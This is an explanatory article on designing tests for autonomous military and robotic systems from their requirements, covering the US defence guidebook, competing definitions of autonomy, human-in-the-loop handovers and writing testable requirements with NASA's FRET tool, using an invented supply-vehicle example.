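# Designing tests for autonomous systems from their requirements, including tests of operator trust and control

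## What is tested when a machine takes over an operator's decisions

Test and evaluation is the branch of engineering in which people expose a system to chosen conditions, record how it behaves and compare the record with what the system has to do. An autonomous system is roughly a machine that carries out a task without continuous human control, so its behaviour includes decisions a person used to make. A driverless truck, for example, needs working brakes and also has to decide when to use them. Engineers test an ordinary truck and an examiner tests its driver separately, but the tests of a driverless truck have to cover both the vehicle and the driving.

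The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers this problem at book length. The department wrote it mainly for programme managers, test planners, test engineers and analysts on government test teams that work independently of the manufacturer. It covers military systems that act physically on land, in water, in the air or in space, and leaves out business software, decision aids and simple automatic devices. The guidebook is not binding. According to a webinar by CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, the department sets requirements for test programmes in instructions and manuals, and uses guidebooks to give practitioners detailed help with meeting them. The department expects most of the advice to be useful to civilian industry as well.

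### What the operator used to contribute

An operator is the person who directs, supervises or can override a system while it works. The operator of a conventional machine issues commands, but also notices unusual conditions and adjusts to them, which specifications rarely mention. For example, a truck driver slows down for a man in an orange vest waving a flag, even though he appears on no map or in the truck's manual. The Department of Defense bases its case for new test methods on this point. An autonomous system must notice and adjust by itself, so testers have to find out whether it can do so across the range of conditions it may meet.

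Plans for using military equipment have long depended on this human contribution. They leave many assumptions unstated because the people who read them can fill the gaps, but a software designer has to write those assumptions out. Operators also catch bad data. If the navigation display shows the truck in the middle of a lake, the driver can look out of the window and see that the display is wrong. Operators also find uses that the designers never intended. Engineers built the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb to hit fixed targets such as buildings, but aircrews later worked out techniques for hitting moving vehicles with it. According to the guidebook, when an autonomous system needs a comparable adaptation, testers will probably have to do much of the work of proving it, because no crew will be aboard to develop it.

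When a machine replaces a human operator, much of the responsibility for safety also moves to the designer, the developer and the tester, according to the guidebook. Human operators spend years learning to recognise and avoid hazards in the equipment they use. A tester who approves the driverless truck is vouching for some of the judgement that the army would otherwise have trained into a driver.

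### A supply vehicle with a remote operator

One of the guidebook's illustrations is a ground vehicle that drives itself on clear roads. If it detects a construction crew ahead, it pulls over, stops and signals a control room. A remote operator then steers it through the temporary one-lane stretch, and beyond the roadworks the vehicle resumes driving itself. Suppose that an army runs supply vehicles of this kind between two depots, with these invented figures:

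- The vehicle drives at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) on clear roads.
- It must stop at least 5 m short of any person or barrier in its path.
- It must call the operator within 2 s of detecting roadworks.
- One operator is responsible for four vehicles.

The figures interact. The vehicle covers 20 m in 2 s at full speed, so it could call the operator on time and still end up too close to the barrier. A test that checks only the call would miss this. If the operator spends one minute guiding one vehicle past the roadworks, each of the other three can travel 600 m meanwhile, and any of them may also call.

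The guidebook breaks such behaviour into testable parts using the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model from the study of military decision-making. The vehicle's cameras register orange cones and a person (observe). Its software combines the images with the map and classifies the lane as closed, rather than as a lane where somebody has dropped a cone (orient). It selects stopping over driving round (decide), then brakes and sends the call (act). An error early in the loop affects the later steps. If dust on a lens delays detection by half a second, the vehicle travels 5 m further before it begins to brake. With no slack elsewhere, that uses up the whole safety margin, even though the brakes and the planning software work perfectly.

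For this reason, a system can fail even when each component has passed its own tests. The guidebook compares this to an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers first test as a subsystem and then keep evaluating in flight as part of the whole aircraft. For the supply vehicle, a high score for the vision software on stored photographs is useful early evidence, but it does not establish that the vehicle stops in time.

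### The vocabulary of a test

A *requirement* is a checkable statement of what the system must do and under which conditions. For example, the supply vehicle might be required to stop at least 5 m short of any person in its path when driving on a dry paved road at up to 10 m/s. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as paved roads, daylight and no snow. The vehicle need not be able to drive on a snow-covered track, which is outside that domain, but a tester may still want to know whether it detects and reports that it has left familiar conditions.

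A *scenario* is a described sequence of events that testers put the system through. For example, the vehicle approaches at 10 m/s and a dummy in an orange vest slides out from behind a parked truck 40 m ahead. The *pass criterion* is the rule that decides whether the behaviour meets the requirement. In this example, it could be that the vehicle stops with its bumper at least 5 m from the dummy in every run. A gap of 4.8 m would then fail even if the vehicle braked smoothly.

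Engineers distinguish *verification*, which assesses how well a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which assesses whether it meets the sponsor's actual need in the most realistic environment achievable. The supply vehicle could pass verification but fail validation. For example, if it stopped correctly at every barrier but also stopped at every stray traffic cone on the verge to call the operator and wait, it could meet every written requirement and still deliver the supplies a day late.

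*Developmental testing* takes place while engineers can still change the design, mainly to inform those changes. An example is driving a prototype at dummies on a closed track. *Operational testing* examines whether the system works for its real users in realistic conditions, such as when soldiers run four vehicles through a week-long exercise. The guidebook covers developmental testing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since 9 December 2024, sets procedures for operational testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

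The boundary between the two is becoming less sharp. Software changes weekly or even daily in some programmes, and the Department of Defense wants testing to run continuously from the first prototypes into the years after delivery. Its policy already calls for developmental testers to start work while others are still drafting the requirements, so that the key technical requirements are measurable, testable and achievable. But according to the guidebook, this early involvement has often been minimal for traditional systems.

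*Coverage* is the share of relevant conditions, decisions or changes of control that the tests have exercised. *Handovers* are the points at which control passes from machine to human or back. The supply vehicle has at least three: it calls the operator at roadworks, the operator returns control afterwards, and the operator may also take control without being asked. Tests that exercise only the first two cover two of these three handovers. Programmers use a similar term, code coverage, for the proportion of a program's source code that runs during a test. High code coverage indicates little about whether the vehicle has been tested on enough kinds of road.

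Testers cannot cover every combination of conditions. Weather, light, terrain, traffic, bystanders and adversaries all vary, and ten factors with ten settings each already give ten billion combinations. The guidebook estimates billions to trillions for a realistic system. Repeating one test many times is no substitute for varying the conditions. The guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a vision component that has learned to trigger a stop at a certain shade of red, whatever the shape of the object. It would pass a hundred runs past the same clean stop sign, but a single run past a red awning would expose the fault.

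### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Test results are supposed to help people decide when to depend on a machine, and that decision involves trustworthiness, trust and reliance, which are separate things. *Trustworthiness* is how well, safely and understandably the system performs, and under which conditions. The guidebook puts effective performance first, followed by qualities such as safety, security, reliability, the ability to report problems the system cannot handle, and the ability of humans to control it when something goes wrong. *Trust* is a person's expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain. *Reliance* is what the person does, such as accepting the system's advice or leaving it in control.

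Suppose the supply vehicle stops reliably at barriers by day but often misses them in the dark. These facts describe its trustworthiness. An operator who expects it to stop at night trusts it too much, and relies on it when turning to the other three screens after sunset. A colleague who drives it manually at noon past roadworks, which it could have handled by stopping and calling, trusts it too little, and has little time for manual driving with four vehicles to look after. *Calibrated trust* matches what the system can do, so that people rely on it where it works and not where it fails.

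Tests of the machine can show how much operators should trust it. According to the guidebook, good testing identifies the conditions in which the system performs effectively, those in which it is ineffective or unsafe, and those in which its performance remains uncertain. Operators need to know the uncertain conditions as much as the others, since a vehicle that nobody has tested in fog may perform very well in it. But track tests with dummies can't show what operators believe about the machine, which varies with experience, training and personality. Measuring those beliefs requires tests with people. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a companion guidebook, lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas where testing is critical to avoiding costly rework.

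### In, on and out of the loop

The operator's position affects how much a system's performance depends on the operator. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before the system proceeds. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and may step in. The guidebook's example is a fleet of warehouse robots that a supervisor can shut down. With a *human out of the loop*, the system acts without human oversight.

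These labels more often describe a moment of operation than a machine. On a clear road, the supply vehicle's operator is on the loop. At the roadworks, where the vehicle moves only as the operator steers it, the operator is in the loop. If the radio link drops, the operator is out of the loop, even if they are officially supervising the vehicle. When one of the four vehicles needs the operator's full attention, the operator may in practice be out of the loop for the other three.

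The Department of Defense concludes that testers must evaluate the system with and without human involvement, and must examine the transitions between the two during a scenario. They must also include cases in which the design relies on a human to act and the human fails to do so. For the supply vehicle, this means testing what happens when it calls and nobody answers. A programme that always has an attentive engineer at the remote console will never test that case, so its results will overstate how well the vehicle performs.

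### A problem with a ten-year record

The Pentagon office that sponsored the guidebook has worked on these questions for more than a decade, according to the *Autonomous Systems* page of the Department of War (the Defense Department's newer name). The office held its first workshop in 2015 to identify the challenges of testing autonomous systems, and held further workshops in 2019 and 2022 to collect lessons and good practice. According to the guidebook, survey respondents at the 2022 workshop identified safety as the most critical challenge.

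The 2025 guidebook, which the office published ten years after its first workshop, lists two overarching challenges and thirteen specific ones, which include requirements and human teaming. It states that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often "untestable, or poorly defined". One reason it gives is that the people who write them cannot know in advance every situation the system will meet. It also states that models and measures of human-autonomy teaming are not yet mature. The lists of challenges are based on the judgement of experienced practitioners, not on counts of failed programmes, so they cannot show how much harm bad requirements have done.

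The two difficulties are connected because the definition of autonomy affects which requirements are written, and the requirements affect what is tested. In the supply vehicle example, if the army's definition covers only driving on clear roads, the stop and the call to the operator may count as just a safety feature, and nobody may write a requirement for how the operator takes over. If somebody does write one, it has to state a limit such as "within 2 s" to be testable, because no measured delay can violate "the vehicle shall alert the operator promptly". If the test team then checks that limit only in daylight, with one vehicle and an operator waiting for the alert, the results apply only to those conditions and don't justify the same trust from an operator responsible for four vehicles at night.

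## Choosing the definition of autonomy that the tests rest on

Engineers, psychologists and policymakers define autonomy differently, and what a tester examines depends on the definition. Some definitions concern the tasks people hand over to a machine. Others concern how the machine handles unexpected events, how much a person still does, or whether a weapon chooses its own targets. A test team rarely has the authority to decide which definition is right, but it needs to know which one its requirements are based on.

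### Delegated tasks and decisions

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook defines a system as autonomous if people have delegated a task to it and it can carry out the task without external control. Artificial intelligence, which need not involve machine learning, is one way to achieve this. The supply vehicle would still be autonomous if programmers had written every rule in its software by hand.

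Under this definition, the tester starts by listing the delegated tasks. The guidebook lists ten for a ground vehicle, including some that are easy to overlook if the tester thinks only of driving. The vehicle has to keep to the road, avoid traffic, obey signals and find its destination, but also hear sirens, communicate with bystanders and monitor its fuel. The supply vehicle's four invented figures cover speed, stopping distance, the call to the operator and the number of vehicles per operator. A test plan built only on those figures would not check how the vehicle responds to an ambulance coming up from behind.

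In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), Sparrow, Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research body that advises the US government, look at the decisions inside each task. They divide machine decision-making into perceiving, reasoning and selecting an action, and point out that the machine makes decisions in all three. A person looking down the road simply sees two cones and a worker, but the machine has to decide whether a sensor signal comes from an object, what kind of object it is, and how many there are.

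This lengthens the tester's list, because the same bad outcome can have several causes. If the supply vehicle drives into the roadworks, its software may have failed to detect the cones, detected them but classified the lane as open, or classified the lane as closed and planned a route around the cones. A camera may also have failed before the software made any decision. Each fault needs a different repair, and a video of the collision will not show which one occurred. Sparrow and colleagues therefore want testers to record the machine's internal processing as well as its movements.

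Delegation alone is a very broad criterion. It covers even anti-lock brakes, which decide when to release and reapply the brakes. Sparrow and colleagues accept them as an autonomous capability but see no new testing problem in them, because the decision depends on a simple threshold applied to one easily understood sensor. As engineers add sensors and let software combine them to steer, accelerate and brake, the possible combinations become too numerous to test in full. Sparrow and colleagues don't specify how many sensors it takes to reach this point, so the test team has to decide which functions to test as autonomous. For the supply vehicle, the team could sensibly include the decision to brake and leave the anti-lock mechanism to ordinary brake tests.

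### Situations that nobody programmed

A Defense Department working group on testing autonomy gives a narrower definition in its strategy for 2015 to 2018. The group says that *automation* performs well-defined tasks with predetermined responses, while *autonomy* can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment. *T&E of Autonomous Systems* (Strausberger, 2017), a slide presentation from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, quotes this definition.

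This definition roughly describes what the human operator used to contribute, but it is hard to test because testers can't list situations that nobody has anticipated. They can instead use the developers' requirements and training data to list the situations the developers prepared for. An independent team can then devise scenarios outside that list, such as a burst water main flooding the road, and keep them secret. Each scenario is a surprise only once, because it becomes a programmed situation after the developers see it and write a response.

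A machine can be autonomous under one definition but not the other. Suppose the supply vehicle runs on 5,000 handwritten rules. It is autonomous under the guidebook's definition because it drives without external control. Under the working group's definition, it may count only as automation unless the rules combine to handle cases their programmers did not foresee. A team that classifies it as automation might check each programmed response but never test the vehicle on a flooded road.

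### Levels for a whole system

Many schemes grade autonomy instead of treating it as present or absent. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known early scale, which has ten steps, in a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the lowest step, the person decides. At the fifth, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the sixth, it tells the person what it is about to do, early enough for the person to stop it. At the highest, it decides everything, including whether to tell the person anything.

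A tester using this scale lists the approvals, vetoes and reports that pass between machine and operator. Suppose the supply vehicle announces that it will overtake a parked truck in 3 seconds unless the operator objects. If operators need 5 seconds to understand the picture and press the button, they cannot veto the manoeuvre in time, and the vehicle is in practice higher on the scale than its designers intended.

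The scale that carmakers and regulators use most is SAE J3016, from the engineering standards body SAE International. Its April 2021 edition defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5:

- At levels 0 to 2, a human drives or constantly supervises, with increasing assistance.
- At level 3, the system drives within its operational design domain, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks.
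- At level 4, the system can bring itself to a safe state within its domain even if nobody responds.
- At level 5, the system can drive wherever a human driver reasonably could.

The supply vehicle is at level 4 on clear roads if it can always pull over and stop without help. If it ever needs the operator to take over while it is moving, it is at level 3. A tester can check a claim of level 4 by staging roadworks, leaving the operator's chair empty and seeing whether the vehicle reaches a safe stop. But the level doesn't show whether the operator can then steer the vehicle through the roadworks, which the supplies also depend on. SAE assigns levels to the driving feature in use, not permanently to a vehicle, and advises against the word "autonomous" because people use it in too many senses.

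### Levels for each function, mission and environment

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the idea of a single scale by dividing a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. On a clear road, the supply vehicle performs all four. At the roadworks, the operator decides and steers, but software may still select the camera images and outline the cones on the operator's screen.

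A tester who classifies the roadworks phase as "manual" might not test the software there. But if the software fails to outline a cone, an operator who has come to depend on the outlines may hit it. A tester using this scheme therefore records who performs each function in each phase of the journey, and tests the functions the machine performs even when a person is steering.

The Department of Defense similarly says in its guidebook that a system can have different levels of autonomy at the same time for different tasks or situations. Testers need to fully understand those levels and their safeguards.

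None of these scales grades the difficulty of the job. Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a framework from a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, does so by rating a system on three axes: the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its environment, and its independence from humans. A supply vehicle that drives itself through a crowded market is no more independent than one that drives itself along an empty depot road, but its job is much harder. Even three grades per axis give 27 combinations, and the tester has to state which of them the test results cover. ALFUS helps more with choosing test conditions than with diagnosis, because it doesn't identify which part of the software failed when a delivery goes wrong.

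### The dispute over levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the department's studies of autonomy levels and recommended abandoning the levels. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, argues that levels focus designers on the computer, when results depend on how the computer and its operator work together. It adds that levels suggest that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps and that a vehicle can stay on one step for a whole mission. The last assumption fails for the supply vehicle, because the division of work between computer and operator changes twice at every set of roadworks.

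The usual defence of numbered autonomy levels is that regulators and buyers need a common scale. They do need common terms, but those terms need not be numbered levels. A transport ministry that wants to require a trained driver in only some vehicles has to describe those vehicles in terms every manufacturer understands, and an army comparing five bids needs the bidders to mean the same thing by their claims. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 analysis, makes a related argument about weapons: states that mean different things by the same words will struggle to agree on rules, and militaries and defence companies need a shared vocabulary before they can settle on development standards.

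For designing tests, the board has the better argument. A vehicle that drives itself along two kilometres of straight road at noon and a taxi that drives itself through a city at night can both be at SAE level 4. A regulator can usefully learn from the shared label that neither relies on a person to reach a safe stop, but a tester learns almost nothing about which roads, hazards and handovers to include.

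Making an autonomy level a contractual goal can also distort a programme. The Department of Defense's guidebook cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The guidebook applies the law to numerical thresholds in policy, but the same could happen with autonomy levels. For example, a supplier whose contract requires level 4 could comply by narrowing the operational design domain to easy roads.

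### A threshold in weapons policy

The guidebook contrasts numerical thresholds with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which is binding policy within the department. The directive uses an action as its threshold. It classes a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes *operator-supervised* weapons, which a person can stop but which need no further input. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

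The threshold for autonomy depends on who selects the target, not on how sophisticated the machine is. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track potential targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which to engage. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from a slightly different three before the military puts them into use. Semi-autonomous weapons, and some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles, do not need these approvals.

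A tester working from the directive has to list every mode in which the weapon could select a target and find out whether it ever engages one the operator did not select. For a supervised weapon, the tester must also check whether the operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The directive also requires a weapon to break off or request more operator input if it cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended.

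One difficulty with applying these categories, according to Just Security, is that a weapon's category can depend on how its users choose to run it. Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself under an operator's supervision. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to strike, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in use. A test that follows only the approved procedure would not show what the drone does if somebody selects the wrong setting, so testers have to cover what it can do as well as what its users are permitted to let it do.

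The other difficulty is the phrase "specific target group". The directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as one example, and it excludes a general class such as all tanks of one model. Just Security describes a hypothetical commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may still attack them one by one, and until someone decides, a tester cannot score the run as a pass or a failure.

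Critics also question which parts of a system count as the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, argues that the definition should cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, even when it is separate from the drone or missile that strikes. If a command-post program chooses a target and the missile only flies to it, a test of the missile alone will miss the most important decision.

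The directive does not cover the supply vehicle, because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. The vehicle could run over a road worker without breaching the directive's rules on selecting targets. If the army mounted a gun on the vehicle that chose its own targets, the directive would apply, but its definition would still concern the shooting, not the braking. The Department of Defense nevertheless recommends in its guidebook that testers apply the directive's principles to all autonomous systems as good practice.

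### Which version of the directive applies

The text above took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from November 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the new directive kept the old definition of an autonomous weapon. One small change, from "a human operator" to "an operator", makes no difference to a tester because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, still quoted the older wording in March 2026, although it gave January 2023 as the date of the latest revision. It is therefore safer to copy the definition from the directive itself.

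In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive again within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending. A test plan that relies on the directive should therefore name the edition it uses, and the team should check for a newer one before seeking approval.

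The memorandum also indicates that a revision has to be consistent with its requirement that AI systems for national security be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining a level of performance outside the intended operating conditions. For a system like the supply vehicle, that would mean testing on the snow-covered track even though the operational design domain excludes snow.

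### The definitions applied to the supply vehicle

| Definition | What it brings into the test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated tasks and decisions | Every task handed to the vehicle, including hearing sirens and calling the operator, and the decisions within each task | A lower limit, since anti-lock brakes also qualify |
| Response to unprogrammed situations | Surprises, such as a flooded road | The planned stop and call at roadworks |
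| Sheridan and Verplank's ten steps | Approvals, vetoes and reports to the operator | Weather, terrain and errors in sensing |
| SAE J3016 levels | Driving on clear roads, and a safe stop when nobody answers | Whether the operator can guide the vehicle past the roadworks and the supplies arrive |
| Levels for each function | Software that outlines cones while the operator steers | The difficulty of the road and the mission |
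| ALFUS | Missions and roads of differing difficulty, with differing amounts of human help | Which part of the software caused a failure |
| Directive 3000.09 | Nothing, because the vehicle is unarmed | The whole vehicle |

For this vehicle, delegated tasks are the best starting point because they cover the most behaviour and the other schemes can add detail to the list. Combining each of the guidebook's ten tasks with each of the four functions from Parasuraman et al. gives a grid of 40 entries. In each entry, the tester records whether the vehicle or the operator does the work on clear roads, and whether that changes at roadworks. The three ALFUS axes then help to choose the conditions, and the independent team adds its secret scenarios. The SAE level can go on the cover page for the regulator.

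### Counting loop positions and changes

The grid shows who does what, but not when this changes and the human moves between being in, on and out of the loop. The Congressional Research Service applies these labels to whole classes of weapon, and describes semi-autonomous missiles as having a human in the loop. With a "fire and forget" missile, however, a person chooses the target but nobody approves the course corrections after launch, so the human's position changes during a single attack.

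A system that can be in any of three positions can move from each one to either of the other two, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 directed changes. The direction matters because taking control and giving it back are different jobs. The supply vehicle can make all six:

- **On to in:** the vehicle calls at roadworks and the operator starts steering.
- **In to on:** the operator hands back control beyond the roadworks and resumes watching.
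- **On to out:** the radio link drops on a clear road.
- **Out to on:** the link returns and the operator resumes watching.
- **In to out:** the link drops while the operator is steering past the road crew.
- **Out to in:** the vehicle reaches roadworks unsupervised, and the operator has to take over without having watched the approach.

Together with the three positions themselves, that makes nine items to test. The guidebook singles out the change from out of the loop to in the loop as potentially key to the system's trustworthiness when it happens at a critical time. Nine is a minimum because the same change can start in different ways. For example, the operator may move from on the loop to in the loop because the vehicle requested it, or without being asked.

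The design may also rely on a person who does not respond. When the operator is in the loop, the vehicle may wait for a steering command that never comes. When the operator is on the loop, the vehicle may head for a hazard it has not recognised while the operator, who should stop it, is looking at another screen. A person can also fail to act in any of the four changes that end with the operator in or on the loop, since each needs somebody to take the controls or resume watching. These six cases bring the total to 15.

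That total is for one vehicle, and the operator has four. Three positions for each of four vehicles give 3⁴ = 81 combinations, but the operator can steer only one vehicle at a time, which leaves 48: 16 in which the operator is steering none of the vehicles and 32 in which the operator is steering one. If the vehicles are interchangeable, only nine distinct patterns remain, and a test team could stage all of them. One of those patterns, which a test with a single vehicle could never produce, has the operator steering one vehicle after losing track of the other three.

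## Writing requirements that a test can fail

A test team can work out what to stage from the supply vehicle's 15 positions, changes of control and failures to act, but each item also needs a requirement that defines what counts as failing. In theory, a good set of requirements lets one company design an acceptable system and a separate team test it. The Department of Defense says this is manageable for hardware, power and communications, but often not for autonomous behaviour.

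### The arm that may not touch anything

In the department's example, a team of systems engineers wants a robot arm to avoid objects in its workspace while it grasps a tool. The department describes two ways in which this seemingly easy job often goes wrong.

Engineers sometimes specify every detail and leave the autonomy designer nothing to design. Because they know little about autonomy, they write both "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool". The tool is an object, so no arm can satisfy both. They may then replace "objects" with a list of forbidden objects, but no list can include everything that might turn up in the workspace, so an arm that knocks over an unlisted coffee cup would pass.

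In the other case, the engineers delete each autonomous behaviour as untestable or too vague, until only a general statement remains, such as "the arm shall operate safely". The designer cannot tell from that statement what the arm should do, and the tester cannot name a movement that would violate it.

A better requirement would define the exception by the task, allowing the arm to touch only the tool it was ordered to fetch and the surface under that tool. A camera can record a violation of that rule whatever object the arm touches.

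The department wants requirements to be specific, verifiable, clear, accurate, feasible, necessary, consistent and explicit. The first arm requirement is inconsistent and the second is unverifiable. It is easier to overlook whether a requirement is necessary. If the army delivers supplies only by day, for example, a requirement to drive at night adds months of tests and may exclude a vehicle that could do the job.

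### What a requirement has to state

At the Institute for Defense Analyses, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, describe each decision as a triple: the data the system receives, the decision it produces, and the environment in which that decision is suitable. They attach measures to each decision, which makes four things to write down. For the supply vehicle and a person on the road, these are:

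- the decision, which is whether to stop or drive on
- the knowledge it needs, such as the person's position, the vehicle's own speed and the state of the road
- the standard for judging the decision, which is a gap of at least 5 m
- the conditions in which the vehicle has to decide, such as a dry paved road in daylight

Tate and colleagues use a driverless tractor-trailer as an example. Some of its measures are pass or fail, such as whether it stops within a set distance of a red light. Others are graded, such as the difference between its predicted and actual arrival times. The conditions include the state of the truck as well as the road. For example, the truck may drive only if the pressure in every tyre is between 50 and 60 psi.

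The conditions must also include assumptions that a human would make without being told. A driver told to stop for people will stop for a child, a worker crouching over a cone or somebody lying in the road, but software trained mostly on upright adults may not. If the requirement uses only the word "person", the developer can claim to have met it with one standing dummy, so the requirement should specify which sizes and postures count.

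The Department of Defense advises specifying what the system should do but not how, unless the manner is itself a requirement. People who know a job tend to describe their own way of doing it. For example, "the vehicle shall check its mirrors before pulling out" makes sense for a human driver but is pointless for a vehicle with cameras on every side. The manner matters when other people depend on it. A road crew may need the vehicle to stop instead of swerving around them, even if the swerve would leave a 5 m gap, because they cannot predict where a swerving vehicle will go.

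Tate and colleagues write that specifications for autonomous systems define how the system produces a response. They mean the developer's specification of the decision software, which has to cover events that nobody can list one by one. The army might require the vehicle to reach the depot by noon without using closed roads, and the developer would then specify a method for searching the map. Testers have to check both that the program follows the method and that the method finds acceptable routes, because a program can correctly follow a bad method.

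### From "avoid people" to a measurable stop

Suppose the army's first draft reads "the vehicle shall avoid people". To improve it, the test team needs to know how far ahead the vehicle must detect people. Assume the vehicle takes 1 s to recognise a person and start braking, then slows by 5 m/s every second. At 10 m/s, it travels 10 m before it brakes and another 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m while braking. Adding the 5 m gap gives a detection distance of 25 m.

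| Wording | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| The vehicle shall avoid people. | A vehicle passes if it brushes past a worker with 10 cm to spare. |
| The vehicle shall stop for any person in its path. | A vehicle passes if it stops with its bumper against the worker's vest. |
| The vehicle shall stop at least 5 m short of any person in its path. | Every vehicle fails if somebody steps out 3 m ahead. |
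| The same, for any person who comes into view at least 25 m ahead. | Every vehicle fails at 20 m/s, where it would need 65 m, and on ice. |
| The same, on a dry paved road in daylight, at up to 10 m/s. | Testers can now stage a run and measure the gap. |

The last version does not cover people who appear closer than 25 m. They need a separate requirement, such as that the vehicle start full braking within 1 s. A vehicle that never leaves the depot would meet every version in the table, so the army also needs a requirement about delivery times.

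The requirement uses "comes into view" because a vehicle with a broken camera would never violate a requirement that applied only when the vehicle *detects* a person. The rule that the vehicle must call the operator within 2 s of detecting roadworks has this weakness. It needs a second requirement, for example that the vehicle shall detect roadworks at least 50 m before the first cone.

### The requirement in FRET

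NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) is free software for writing requirements in a restricted form of English. As Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, explain, each sentence has up to five fields around the word "shall": scope, condition, component, timing and response. Only the component and the response are compulsory. The requirement to stop for people could read:

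`in self_driving mode upon person_ahead Vehicle shall before gap_under_5m satisfy stopped`

The writer has to define each name separately. Here, `person_ahead` means that a person comes into view in the vehicle's path, at least 25 m away, under the conditions in the table.

| Field | Entry | Ambiguity it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | `in self_driving mode` | Whether the rule applies while the operator steers past a flagman standing 2 m away. It does not. |
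| Condition | `upon person_ahead` | Whether a person on the verge, or one who steps out 3 m ahead, sets off the rule. |
| Component | `Vehicle` | Who has to comply. If the entry were `Vision_software`, late braking would not count. |
| Timing | `before gap_under_5m` | By when the vehicle must have stopped. |
| Response | `satisfy stopped` | Whether slowing down or steering around the person is enough. It is not. |

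FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic, a mathematical notation for what must be true at which moments, and draws a diagram of its meaning. This can reveal mistakes that are hard to see in the English. In FRET, "before" means only that the vehicle must stop at some point before the gap closes to 5 m, so a vehicle that stopped 6 m away and then rolled into the worker would satisfy the requirement. The army therefore needs a second sentence, using FRET's "until" timing, which says that after stopping for a person the vehicle shall stay stopped until the path is clear.

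### Results from FRET case studies

Farrell and colleagues used FRET on four systems. For an aircraft engine controller, an industrial partner supplied 14 requirements in ordinary English and 20 test cases, which the team turned into 42 FRET requirements. The other systems were a lung ventilator, an inspection rover and a robotic arm that grasps spent rocket stages in orbit. The team could express only 121 of the ventilator's 142 requirements in FRET.

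*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) describes requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. A hazard analysis produced 146 requirements, which the team revised into 117 distinct ones. Some of the 146 combined several duties. One required the robot to track the user, warn at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop, and the team split it into three. Others were duplicates that analysts had written for different hazards.

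The team also had to replace vague words with numbers, which a specialist in robot-assisted dressing supplied from laboratory experience. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another, and "a high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. Clarifying the requirements took about ten hours of discussion with the specialist over ten weeks, much less effort than rebuilding a robot.

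When a writer leaves the timing field empty, FRET takes the requirement to mean that the response must come "eventually". That can be useful in a mathematical proof, but a tester who has waited an hour for the response cannot rule out that it will come in the next minute. Such a requirement can fail in a test only if something else sets a limit, such as the end of the mode the requirement applies to.

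| System | FRET requirements | With "eventually" or no timing |
|---|---|---|
| Engine controller | 42 | 14 |
| Lung ventilator | 121 | 22 |
| Inspection rover | 28 | 13 |
| Grasping arm | 20 | 17 |
| Dressing robot | 117 | 7 |

This applies to 66 of the 211 requirements (31%) in the first four systems. The comparison with the dressing robot is not quite fair, because Farrell and colleagues used older versions of FRET that may have lacked some of the timing options. A different problem affects 44 of the dressing robot's 117 requirements. They use "immediately", which in FRET means within the same time step, so a tester cannot check them with a stopwatch until somebody decides how long a step lasts.

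*FRETting about Requirements* (2021), an earlier paper on the engine controller project, reports that the industrial partner found the FRET versions "much more clear" than the originals. This is one partner's opinion, and none of these studies compared FRET with a careful review in plain English. The grasping-arm project offers firmer evidence that the method is useful. The team turned its requirements into programs that monitored the arm during simulations and laboratory trials, and these programs exposed errors in the requirements.

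### Precise requirements that are wrong

FRET can force a writer to choose a number, but it cannot check whether the number is right. A dressing robot that missed one potential collision in ten would meet the 0.9 threshold. Another requirement is that the robot pause when it has *detected* a potential collision, so missing one would not violate that requirement either. Still, a safety engineer can object to a specific figure like 0.9, which the earlier wording, "a high level of accuracy", did not provide.

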